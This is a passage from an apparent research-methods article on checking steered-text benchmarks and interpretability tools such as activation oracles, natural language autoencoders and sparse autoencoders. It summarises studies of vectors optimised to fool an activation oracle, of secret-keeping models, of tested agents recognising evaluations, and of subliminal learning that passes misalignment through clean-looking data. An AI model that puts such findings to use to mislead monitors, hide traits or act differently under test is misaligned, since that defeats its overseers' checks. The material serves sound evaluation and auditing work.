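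The check could weaken the trait by rejecting the most impatient turns, so annotators would have to confirm that the remaining turns still show impatience. They should also look for instruction violations that the checking model missed. Jain and Sandhu found 54 telecom conversations in which the user failed to take a required action, and their judge model passed 23 of them on every criterion.

An easier first step is to have a skilled person replace the agent in a sample of failed τ-Trait tasks, using the same tools and policy. If the person usually succeeds, the tasks are still solvable with the simulated customer. A better agent can serve the same purpose. In Zhang, Ling and colleagues' *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, a standard agent failed with 61% of difficult simulated customers, while agents that tracked the conversation's state reached their goals 75% to 77% of the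 time.

To support claims about real customers, a benchmark also needs people to do some of the same tasks while acting impatient or confused. People will sometimes forget details or leave early too, so a realistic simulator should make these mistakes about as often as they do. Role-play is an imperfect substitute for real impatience, but it would at least show whether agents fail for similar reasons with people and with steered Llama.

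## Steered text for testing interpretability tools

When an agent fails with a steered customer, someone has to work out whether the agent or the customer caused the failure. Tests of interpretability tools look easier to score, because the experimenter chose which feature to amplify. If a tool describes that feature correctly, its description should fit the resulting text.

But the experimenter knows only which direction they added, not what that direction does in the model without steering, so a description can pass the test and still be wrong about the feature's normal role.

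### The output-based test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of about 12,000 features in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most were SAE features, and the rest were neurons, the individual units of an MLP block. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly, as most published labels do.
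- VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and uses the tokens at the top and bottom of the resulting list.
- TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 short passages and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

The researchers scored each description in two ways. In the input-based test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five than on the other five.

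The output-based test is the matching task described earlier, with one set of texts from steering the feature and two from steering random features. For each set, the steered model continues three neutral openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens at each of four clamping values. Two values raise the feature and two lower it, which gives 12 short texts. The researchers choose values that shift the model's next-token predictions from the unsteered ones by a fixed amount (a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5). GPT-4o mini is the judge, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

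The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with the input-based test first and the output-based test second.

| Evidence | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
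| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The standard method's descriptions of neurons passed the input-based test 85.6% of the time but did little better than guessing on the output-based test. For Gemma's MLP features, the method's score on the output-based test was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is more evidence that a feature's label is a poor guide to what steering with it will do.

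The paper says that the two output-centric methods beat MaxAct on the output-based test for every model and type of feature, but its table shows that MaxAct beat VocabProj and tied with TokenChange on Llama's SAE features. Combining all three methods usually helped, but VocabProj alone had the best output score for neurons.

Guessing makes the output scores look better than they are. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, the share it recognises is

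recognised = (score − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

For Gemma's residual stream features, this gives about 24% for MaxAct and 50% for the joined descriptions.

A low output score can also mean that steering had no visible effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features score lower because they are harder to steer. The test is therefore better for comparing tools on the same features than for judging a single tool.

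Half of the texts, those generated with the feature lowered, may also give the judge very little information. When the researchers raised a feature for "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the model wrote about contagious diseases and an invasion of worms in a barn, but when they lowered it, the model wrote about films and software development. Stronger steering would not necessarily help. On 800 Gemma features, doubling the target KL divergences gave similar scores but worse text, including one completion that mostly repeated "purchase".

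The judge seems adequate. On 100 features, it passed a statistical test of whether it could replace three graduate students doing the same task.

### What a pass establishes

A pass shows that the description fits the steered text better than it fits text from two random features. This test is easy to pass because random features rarely share a topic. A description as broad as "health problems" would probably pick out the epidemic texts. A harder test would use text from features with similar labels for comparison, such as some of the 150 or more Llama features whose labels mention coffee.

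Even a harder test would not show what the feature does at ordinary strength. The researchers fixed the size of the effect, not the activation, so they had to increase a weak feature's activation more to reach the target, possibly well beyond any value it reaches on natural text.

The neutral openings also remove the context in which a feature normally acts. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret the business-competition feature as promoting "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". After "I think", the same feature might produce text about war in general. The description "war" would then pass the test, although it leaves out when the model uses the feature.

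To test how a model ordinarily uses a feature, a team could take natural passages in which the feature is active, set the feature to zero and see which next-token predictions change. A good description of the feature should let the team predict those changes too.

### A feature that passes one test and fails the other

The blog post version of the paper *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a Gemma feature that activates on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". The feature promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", and may help the model write phrases like "election year".

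Suppose amplifying this feature fills the text with mentions of weeks and days, and one of the two random features produces text about parliament. The results below are invented.

| Description | Average activation (should activate / should not) | Set the judge picks |
|---|---|---|
| Political events | 4.0 / 0.1 (pass) | Parliament (fail) |
| Units of time | 0.1 / 0.2 (fail) | Weeks and days (pass) |
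| Active on events, promotes units of time | 3.5 / 0.1 (pass) | Weeks and days (pass) |

A team that ran only the output-based test would accept "units of time" as the feature's description. If the team then used the feature to detect mentions of time in natural text, it would mostly find passages about elections and funerals.

A description that passes both tests may still be incomplete. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 13% of cases, the two descriptions had no clear relation to each other.

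### When the test and the tool share a source

A single SAE can supply the steering direction, the label that serves as the correct answer, and the training data for the tool under test. An error in the SAE or its labels may then go unnoticed because every part of the test repeats it.

This could happen with *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which injects an SAE feature's direction into a language model and trains the model to complete the phrase "The target concept is:" with an existing explanation of that feature. If 20 of 100 such explanations are wrong, a tool that reproduces all 100 scores 100% against them, while a tool that describes every feature correctly scores 80%.

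Steered text can expose a wrong label because the text depends on the feature's direction, not its label, but it cannot expose a fault in the direction itself. Suppose an SAE has merged flattery and agreement into one feature, although the model represents them separately. Amplifying that feature produces both, and the label and the tool's output will probably mention both, so the test appears to succeed. To catch this error, a team needs a direction derived another way, such as from contrastive pairs for flattery alone.

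Smaller overlaps can also favour one tool over another. TokenChange builds its descriptions by amplifying the feature, which is also how the output-based test works. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that MaxAct may have had an advantage in a separate human evaluation, because its descriptions came from the same data that the raters used to check them. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the descriptions, so a judge from another model family would be a sensible precaution.

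### Tools that read injected activations

Some tools describe activations directly, and researchers can test them without generating any text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. A researcher can give the trained copy an activation and ask, for example, whether the user is a man or a woman.

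The activation enters the oracle through steering. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of any length, but it gives the oracle the same input for v and 10v. Injecting a bare steering vector can therefore test whether the oracle identifies the concept, but not whether it distinguishes weak steering from strong. The oracle also has its own strength setting, which *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the steering coefficient and lists with a default of 1. A benchmark should report this setting along with the strength used on the model being read.

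A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to try to rebuild the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether these descriptions identify an injected concept. It uses 58 concepts adapted from Lindsey's introspection experiments and builds a contrastive vector for each from 64 pairs of passages, so the vectors do not come from the tool being tested.

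The experimenters run a Qwen model on 48 ordinary web documents and add the vector at every position in layer 12. The NLA describes the resulting activations, and a judge model checks whether the description mentions the concept. Steering does not change the documents' text, so the NLA cannot find the concept by recovering the wording.

The experimenters also excluded one concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. Without this check, a tool could lose points for failing to find a concept that the vector did not contain.

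In most of these tests, the added vector is as long as a typical activation in that layer. That is twice the strength that worked best for the Eiffel Tower feature, so an NLA could do well on these tests and still miss a concept at natural strength. Some of the study's experiments vary the strength, and their results are a better guide to sensitivity.

Counting mentions also favours tools that add unsupported details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard NLA training continues, the explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. A test should therefore include unsteered documents and count how often the tool names each concept there. If it mentions bread in 60% of its descriptions of documents steered with the bread vector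 and 50% of its descriptions of unsteered documents, the 60% is little evidence that it detects the steering.

### Vectors built to fool an oracle

Instead of choosing a concept's vector and asking an oracle to name it, *Dreaming Vectors* starts with a random vector and adjusts it until the oracle gives a chosen answer. The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and its activation oracle. In one, the question was which group of animals the model was thinking about, and the target answer was "Bird". The search minimises

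loss = max(0, −log P(Bird) − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

The first term reaches zero when the oracle is about 99% confident, and the second keeps the vector's length close to 1.

The author then searched for a second vector, with an extra penalty for changing Gemma's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. This vector had to get the intended answer from the oracle while changing the model as little as possible. Both searches succeeded. The author then added each vector to Gemma at layer 21 with a strength of 300 and asked it to name five animals.

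| Vector | Change in final layer (mean squared) | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger, penguin |
| First | 52 | Sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal, wren |
| Second | 1.5 | Dog, cat, elephant, giraffe, lion |

The second vector produced no mention of birds, even at a strength of 1,000, where the text became incoherent. The result was the same in three attempts. An oracle can therefore report a concept with near-certainty even when the vector has no visible effect on the model's writing.

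There are two possible explanations. The vector may represent birds in a way that later layers don't use, in which case the oracle is right about the concept and only the steering test fails. Or the vector may simply steer the oracle, which is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma, into writing "Bird". The author doubts the second explanation because the oracle receives the vector at a much earlier layer than the one where the vector steers Gemma, but did not test this. An oracle built from a different model would help distinguish the two explanations.

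The project took about 20 hours, and the second kind of vector worked reliably only for birds. Even the ordinary vectors were inconsistent. By the author's rough estimate, steering worked about 40% of the time in most examples and about 30% of the time for sycophancy. One vector meant to convey that the user was a man also made Gemma answer in Dutch. The search deliberately looks for unusual vectors, so its success is little evidence of how often an oracle is wrong on natural activations.

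Steered text may not have a single correct answer for a tool to find. The oracle also recognised contrastive vectors built for the same concepts, although nearly all the optimised vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with them. If two almost perpendicular directions can both make a model write about birds, a tool that reads the text cannot be expected to identify which one the experimenter added.

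### Secrets trained into a model

Researchers can also create test cases with known answers by fine-tuning a model. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. Their oracle, which reads a model's activations, identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Fine-tuning doesn't add a vector to the activations as steering does, so they come from the model's own processing.

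The drawback is that nobody knows whether the secret is present in the activations the oracle receives. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, and their oracles for open models recovered only about 14% of the facts when given a person's name. The trained models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The facts may not be firmly encoded in the activations, so some of the failures may not be due to the oracle. An experimenter who injects a vector at least knows that it is in the activations.

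Secrets do not remove the circularity problem either. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on a secret-keeping model is especially bad at reading it. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on those versions' activations. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the hidden word in models trained only on the word game and willing to give hints.

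| Oracle trained on | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. Perhaps these oracles learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout their training and did not help them answer any question. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between them were smaller.

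Sharing a source can therefore lower a tool's score as well as raise it. A team that trains an oracle on a steered generator's activations should check that the oracle can still report the steered trait.

### Synthetic data with every feature known

With steering, the experimenter knows only one of the thousands of features in a model's activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes every feature known by using artificial activations instead of a language model's. It creates 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, one for each feature, and builds each activation as a weighted sum of about 34 of them plus a constant, the same form as an SAE's reconstruction. To imitate real concepts, it makes some features tend to occur together and arranges many in hierarchies, where a specific feature (golden retriever, say) can be active only when a general one (dog) is.

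An SAE trained on these activations should recover the directions and detect when each feature is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure detection with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of active cases detected). The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974, so most of the information the SAEs missed was available in the activations. The SAEs had 4,096 features to represent four times as many features in the data. The researchers chose this limit because real SAEs are probably also too small.

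The benchmark also revealed a failure in Matching Pursuit SAEs that tests on steered text could easily miss. These SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other designs but were worse at finding the true features. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved but the match to the true features got worse.

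This approach involves no language, so it provides no text to read or behaviour to steer and cannot test whether a description is any good. It also assumes that features are linear directions, and the researchers had to guess how many features a real model has and how they relate. They treat the benchmark as a minimum standard because an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model, though one that passes could still fail there.

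Researchers can also use known features to test the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data and includes a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, and three deliberately broken ones. Two of the broken SAEs have random weights, and the third has its directions shuffled. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the broken ones last.

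A test based on steered text can borrow part of this idea. If a team shuffles the descriptions so that each goes with the wrong feature, about a third should still pass. A much higher rate would mean that the descriptions are too vague or that something besides their content is influencing the judge. For the upper control, a person could read the steered texts for 50 features and write a description of each, since no perfect descriptions exist. If the judge often fails to match even these descriptions to new texts from the same features, the tool is probably not the cause of its low scores.

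## Checking a steered test set before a benchmark relies on it

The team now has 500 replies from a generator steered towards sycophancy. Before anyone's score depends on these replies, the team needs to find out how many are really sycophantic, what else sets them apart, and whether tested systems would rank in the same order on natural replies. The checks work best in a fixed order because most reuse material from an earlier check. The team should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results.

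### Build matched sets from the same prompts

The team should answer the same prompts in several ways and compare the resulting sets.

| Comparison | What a difference points to |
|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered replies | Everything that steering changed |
| Random-vector and unsteered replies | Damage that any vector of that length would do |
| Steered and prompted sycophantic replies | Traces peculiar to steering |
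| Unsteered and natural honest replies | The generator's own style |
| Steered and natural sycophantic replies | Distribution shift |

Natural replies come with their own prompts, so it is easiest to have the generator answer those same prompts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses this kind of matching for audits, in which one model builds a test scenario for another. It compares each synthetic transcript with a real transcript of the same task, so an unusual task can't explain the difference. It also compares each of 50 synthetic transcripts with all 50 real ones, which brings differences between tasks back in. A team that makes both comparisons can tell whether its replies or its prompts are odd.

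### Have people label a blind sample

The team should draw 200 of the 500 steered replies at random, before any filtering, and mix them with replies from the other sets. At least two people should label each reply without knowing which set it came from. They should use a written definition of sycophancy and record whether each case is blatant or subtle.

A forced-choice test is a good way to check separately whether replies look real. *OSynth* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic meeting transcripts, showed 24 people pairs of excerpts, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was synthetic. They identified plain model output in 79.6% of trials and OSynth's improved transcripts in 56.3%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the improved transcripts were hard to spot but not indistinguishable from real ones.

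Ratings on a scale are harder to interpret. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five people rated each generated scenario, and the average realism rating was 4.10 out of 5. To know whether that is high, a team would need the same people to rate real conversations.

### Work out what label errors do to a score

Here is an invented example. The raters find that 164 of the 200 audited replies are sycophantic, so about 82% of the items are valid, give or take 5 percentage points. A detector fails to flag 30% of the 500 replies. Its failure rate on the valid items depends on how it treats the invalid ones, which are honest replies with a sycophantic label:

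failure rate on valid items = (0.30 − 0.18 × failure rate on invalid items) / 0.82

If the detector fails on 10% of the invalid items, its failure rate on the valid items is (0.30 − 0.018) / 0.82 ≈ 34%. If it fails on 60% of the invalid items, that rate is (0.30 − 0.108) / 0.82 ≈ 23%.

Two detectors could have the same overall score but behave very differently. One has a 10% failure rate on invalid items because it flags 90% of the honest replies, perhaps in reaction to traces of steering. The other catches more sycophancy and flags fewer honest replies.

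The 5-point margin on validity matters less, since it moves either result by only about 2 points. The team can estimate the detector's real failure rate by counting its failures among the 164 replies that people confirmed as sycophantic. That estimate has a margin of about 7 points, which shrinks if the team labels more of the set.

Label errors also affect comparisons between systems. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) calculates what happens when test items come in pairs with opposite labels and the labels are swapped in a random fraction ε of the pairs. On average, the measured gap between two systems' scores shrinks to (1 − 2ε) of its true size, so random swaps can hide a difference but not create one. With 10% of pairs swapped, a 10-point gap would look like 8 points.

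According to the paper, errors that depend on the score could instead enlarge the gap. This is a real possibility with steered data, because a detector that reacts to traces of steering gets credit for flagging the invalid items and could therefore score higher than a better detector.

### Train a classifier to find artifacts

A simple classifier can test for steering artifacts by trying to separate steered negatives from natural negatives. Steered negatives are replies that a steered model wrote but that people judged honest. Neither group is sycophantic, so if the classifier can tell them apart, it must be using something else. Separating sycophantic replies from honest ones is a less informative test, because the classifier may be detecting sycophancy itself.

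The audit supplies 36 steered negatives, and labelling the rest of the set would bring the total to about 90. The team can also generate replies by steering with random vectors, though these won't contain artifacts that only the sycophancy vector causes. The classifier should use simple measurements such as word counts, length, punctuation and opening phrases.

A single feature that gives away the label can be enough to ruin a dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that in a popular collection of real and fake news articles, the name "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Labeling articles real only if they contain that name would be about 99.6% accurate, slightly better than the 99.1% accuracy of the study's best trained classifier.

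Artifacts are usually less obvious, so the team needs to know what score could arise by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives a careful method for a different kind of test, in which some problems contain a flawed value. It trains a logistic regression and a random forest to spot the flawed problems from their stated values alone, using five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times.

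The study then shuffles the labels 10,000 times and repeats the training. If r of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one,

p = (1 + r) / 10,001

An earlier run with only 50 shuffles could not give a p-value below 0.02, which is too coarse for a study that has to correct for running twelve such tests. A failed search for a cue also doesn't prove that no classifier could find one.

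The classifier may succeed only because the generator writes differently from the natural source. To check this, the team should retrain it to distinguish the generator's unsteered honest replies from natural ones. If the AUROC is 0.90 for steered against natural negatives but 0.60 for unsteered against natural negatives, steering has probably left clear traces of its own.

The last step is to run the trained classifier on the benchmark as if it were a sycophancy detector. If it scores 0.85, a tested system could get the same score without recognising any sycophancy.

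### Match length and style

If the classifier finds artifacts, the team can pair each sycophantic reply with an honest one of similar length, format and level of detail, then run the classifier again.

Wu and Wei (2026) match examples much more closely in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They found that the label can be predicted from the words alone in many public safety datasets, so probes score near the maximum after very little training. They built new datasets from minimal pairs, in which two examples share every word except those that decide the label.

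In one sycophancy pair, a user asks which political party someone belongs to and suggests an answer. The assistant replies "Yes, that's right" in both versions. Only the user's suggestion changes, from a false answer to a true one, so a detector given only the reply can do no better than chance.

A team could adapt this for steered text. If a steered reply endorses a false claim without repeating it, the team can change the user's message to make the claim true. The same reply is then honest, and any traces of steering appear in both versions of the exchange. This works only for sycophantic agreement with a false claim, not for excessive praise, and someone would have to check that the reply still makes sense.

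Even minimal pairs can contain cues that reveal the label. On the statements about people's given names in Wu and Wei's factual data, a classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85. The true answer in these statements often resembles the full name already in the sentence, as with "Genichi Kawakami" and "Gen'ichi".

### Repeat with a second generator

The team should then make a second set with a generator from another model family, using a new vector for the same property. If detector A scores higher than detector B on the first set (0.91 to 0.86) but lower on the second (0.79 to 0.85), A has probably learned something about the first generator.

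The best evidence that scores can depend on the source of the data comes from research on detecting prompt attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. For one Llama model, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across the four main models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

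A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to get the label right. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and adversarial training, did not eliminate the drop in accuracy.

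When a steered benchmark's positives and negatives come from different processes, good results on a held-out part of the set can be falsely reassuring. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, scored 0.911 on validation data from the same source as its training data but 0.496 on an outside dataset.

Deshpande and colleagues say that detectors trained on steered text need testing on an independent collection of real harmful content before deployment. A second generator doesn't replace that test, because two steered models can produce the same artifacts. If the ranking changes between the two generators or on natural replies, the team shouldn't publish a ranking.

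### Filter without narrowing the set

The simplest response to invalid items is to remove them. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way to do this for synthetic training data. A language model that took no part in generating the examples labels each one, and the developers discard any whose label differs from the intended one.

Filtering removes many bad items, but also valid items that are difficult for the filtering model. In the next invented example, the filter keeps 90% of the blatant sycophancy, 50% of the subtle sycophancy and 10% of the invalid items. The detector being tested catches 90% of blatant cases and 40% of subtle ones.

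| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, blatant | 270 | 243 |
| Valid, subtle | 140 | 70 |
| Invalid | 90 | 9 |
| Share of items that are valid | 82% | 97% |
| Share of valid items that are subtle | 34% | 22% |
| Detector's failure rate on valid items | 27% | 21% |

Filtering greatly improves the labels, but it also makes the unchanged detector look better. The team could have people review the subtle cases that the filter rejects, or generate more subtle replies until their share returns to 34%. It could also report blatant and subtle sycophancy separately, so the balance between them matters less.

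The filter and the tested system should come from different model families. Otherwise, the filter may remove the items the tested system would get wrong.

### Tested models that recognise an artificial scenario

A chatbot or agent might behave better if it suspects it is being tested, whereas a detector gives the same answer either way. A customer simulated by a steered model could arouse that suspicion by repeating phrases or changing the subject abruptly. The agent's good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it treats real customers.

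The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two measures of evaluation awareness. Unprompted evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output. Prompted evaluation awareness is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. A team needs both, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the study, some suspicion may be unavoidable, since some of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably aren't yet trusted with.

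Starting from a real conversation can make a test more convincing. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions at a natural point. Another model then played the user and supplied tool results for up to three more exchanges, to create situations where the coding agent might exceed its instructions.

A judge model compared 90 of the resulting transcripts with other real sessions and chose the more realistic one in each pair. The continued sessions won 42% of comparisons, their original versions 43%, and scenarios built from scratch 29%. Because even the original sessions won less than 50%, a test needs the win rate of real conversations as a baseline.

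The agents also rarely voiced suspicion that they were being tested. A scan of all 900 continued sessions found five in which the agent seemed unsure whether it was being tested, and none in which it said outright that it was. The same scan flagged 1 of 100 unaltered real sessions. One agent became suspicious because an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

These results are encouraging, but the 90 transcripts came from only ten sessions, and the judge saw the genuine opening of each one. The study therefore shows that a short simulated continuation doesn't make a real session unconvincing, which is easier than simulating a whole session convincingly. The simulated users also weren't steered. A team could run the same kind of test with steering by having a steered model take over as the customer partway through a real support conversation.

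### Hidden traits in data that later models train on

Published test sets can end up in training data, and a model trained on sycophantic replies may become more sycophantic. Less obviously, steered text can also pass on a trait that nobody can see in it.

A language model can pass a trait to another model through training data that doesn't mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that might refer to the trait. They then used the lists to train a "student" that started from the same original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

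Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained on its number lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time. Students trained on its filtered solutions to mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls.

The effect occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models. It also required training, and putting the number lists in a model's prompt had no effect. Testing a model on steered text is therefore unlikely to transmit anything this way.

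Those teachers acquired their traits through prompts or fine-tuning, but steering seems to pass traits on even better. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) compared steered and prompted teachers in four models, again using number lists. Steered teachers passed on animal preferences more strongly in all four. They also slightly raised the probability of whole statements such as "AI is superior to humans", which prompted teachers did not do.

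A student model trained on a steered teacher's outputs may learn the steering vector itself. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) steered teachers with meaningful vectors, random vectors and randomly chosen SAE features. In every case, training moved the student's activations in the direction of the teacher's vector. The student's behaviour changed recognisably only when ordinary steering with that vector could produce a clear trait. So even a control set generated with a random vector can carry a trace of that vector.

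Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also found the vector in students of steered teachers, at the layer where it was added to the teacher. They found no such match in students of prompted teachers, whereas Blank and colleagues found that a single vector explained most of the effect in those students too. The studies agree about steered data, which is what a steered benchmark uses.

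*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. With prompted teachers, subliminal learning depended on the size of the LoRA add-on used for training and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training but 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

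Steered data may be less fragile. Morgulis and Hewitt still found their effect when they trained all the weights, though Blank and colleagues found that the vector transferred more weakly and less consistently then.

For a 500-item benchmark, the risk is probably small. The students in these experiments trained on 10,000 or more examples from a single teacher, mostly lists of numbers. A model trained on a huge dataset containing a few hundred steered replies would be much less exposed. A team that generates thousands of steered replies to train a detector has more reason to worry, especially if the detector and the generator started from the same model.

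Data that look clean need the most care, because someone might reuse the honest half of a benchmark as examples of good behaviour without knowing that the team made it by subtracting the sycophancy vector. Those replies could also carry a hidden trace of the steering, since in Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments, subtracting a vector generally moved the student model in the opposite direction from adding it.

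Auditors may be able to find such traces if they have the original model. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a new vector on the steered number lists, and it closely matched the original. Hadley and Gultepe found that the updates a model would make when training on steered data correlate with the teacher's vector. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that its method for describing hidden traits in words is much less reliable with steered teachers. Having the vector makes auditing easier, which is a good reason to publish it.

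### Releasing harmful text

Publishing a steered test set can do harm if it contains working instructions for a crime, though a sycophancy set poses little risk. Deshpande and colleagues released their code and settings but not the steered text. Anyone who wants the text has to generate it, which they say puts a compute barrier in the way and leaves an audit trail.

Withholding the text is a modest barrier, because the generator is an open model with 7 billion parameters. It also prevents other researchers from checking the labels or looking for artifacts. For dangerous material, a reasonable compromise is to publish the harmless items and summary statistics, and give the rest to researchers who apply for access. Restricting access also helps keep the items out of training data.

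Deshpande and colleagues also warn that a detector's false alarms could disproportionately suppress the speech of groups whose language differs from the training data, though they didn't test for this. A benchmark whose honest replies all come from one generator can't reveal this problem, so it needs naturally occurring honest replies from varied speakers.

### What a benchmark should report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the checks and judge how much weight a score can bear:

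- the generator, the steering vector and how the team made it, the layers, the strength relative to activation length, and the sampling settings
- how many replies the team generated, and how many each filter removed
- how many items people labelled, how often they agreed, and the share of valid items with its margin of error
- how well the artifact classifier separated steered from natural negatives, what score arose by chance, and how well the classifier did on the benchmark itself
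- each tested system's results on steered, prompted and natural items, with blatant and subtle cases shown separately
- the ranking of tested systems with the second generator
- for chatbots and agents, how often they said they were being tested, with the same figure for real conversations
- who can obtain the text, and a warning that models trained on it may pick up traits that filtering cannot remove
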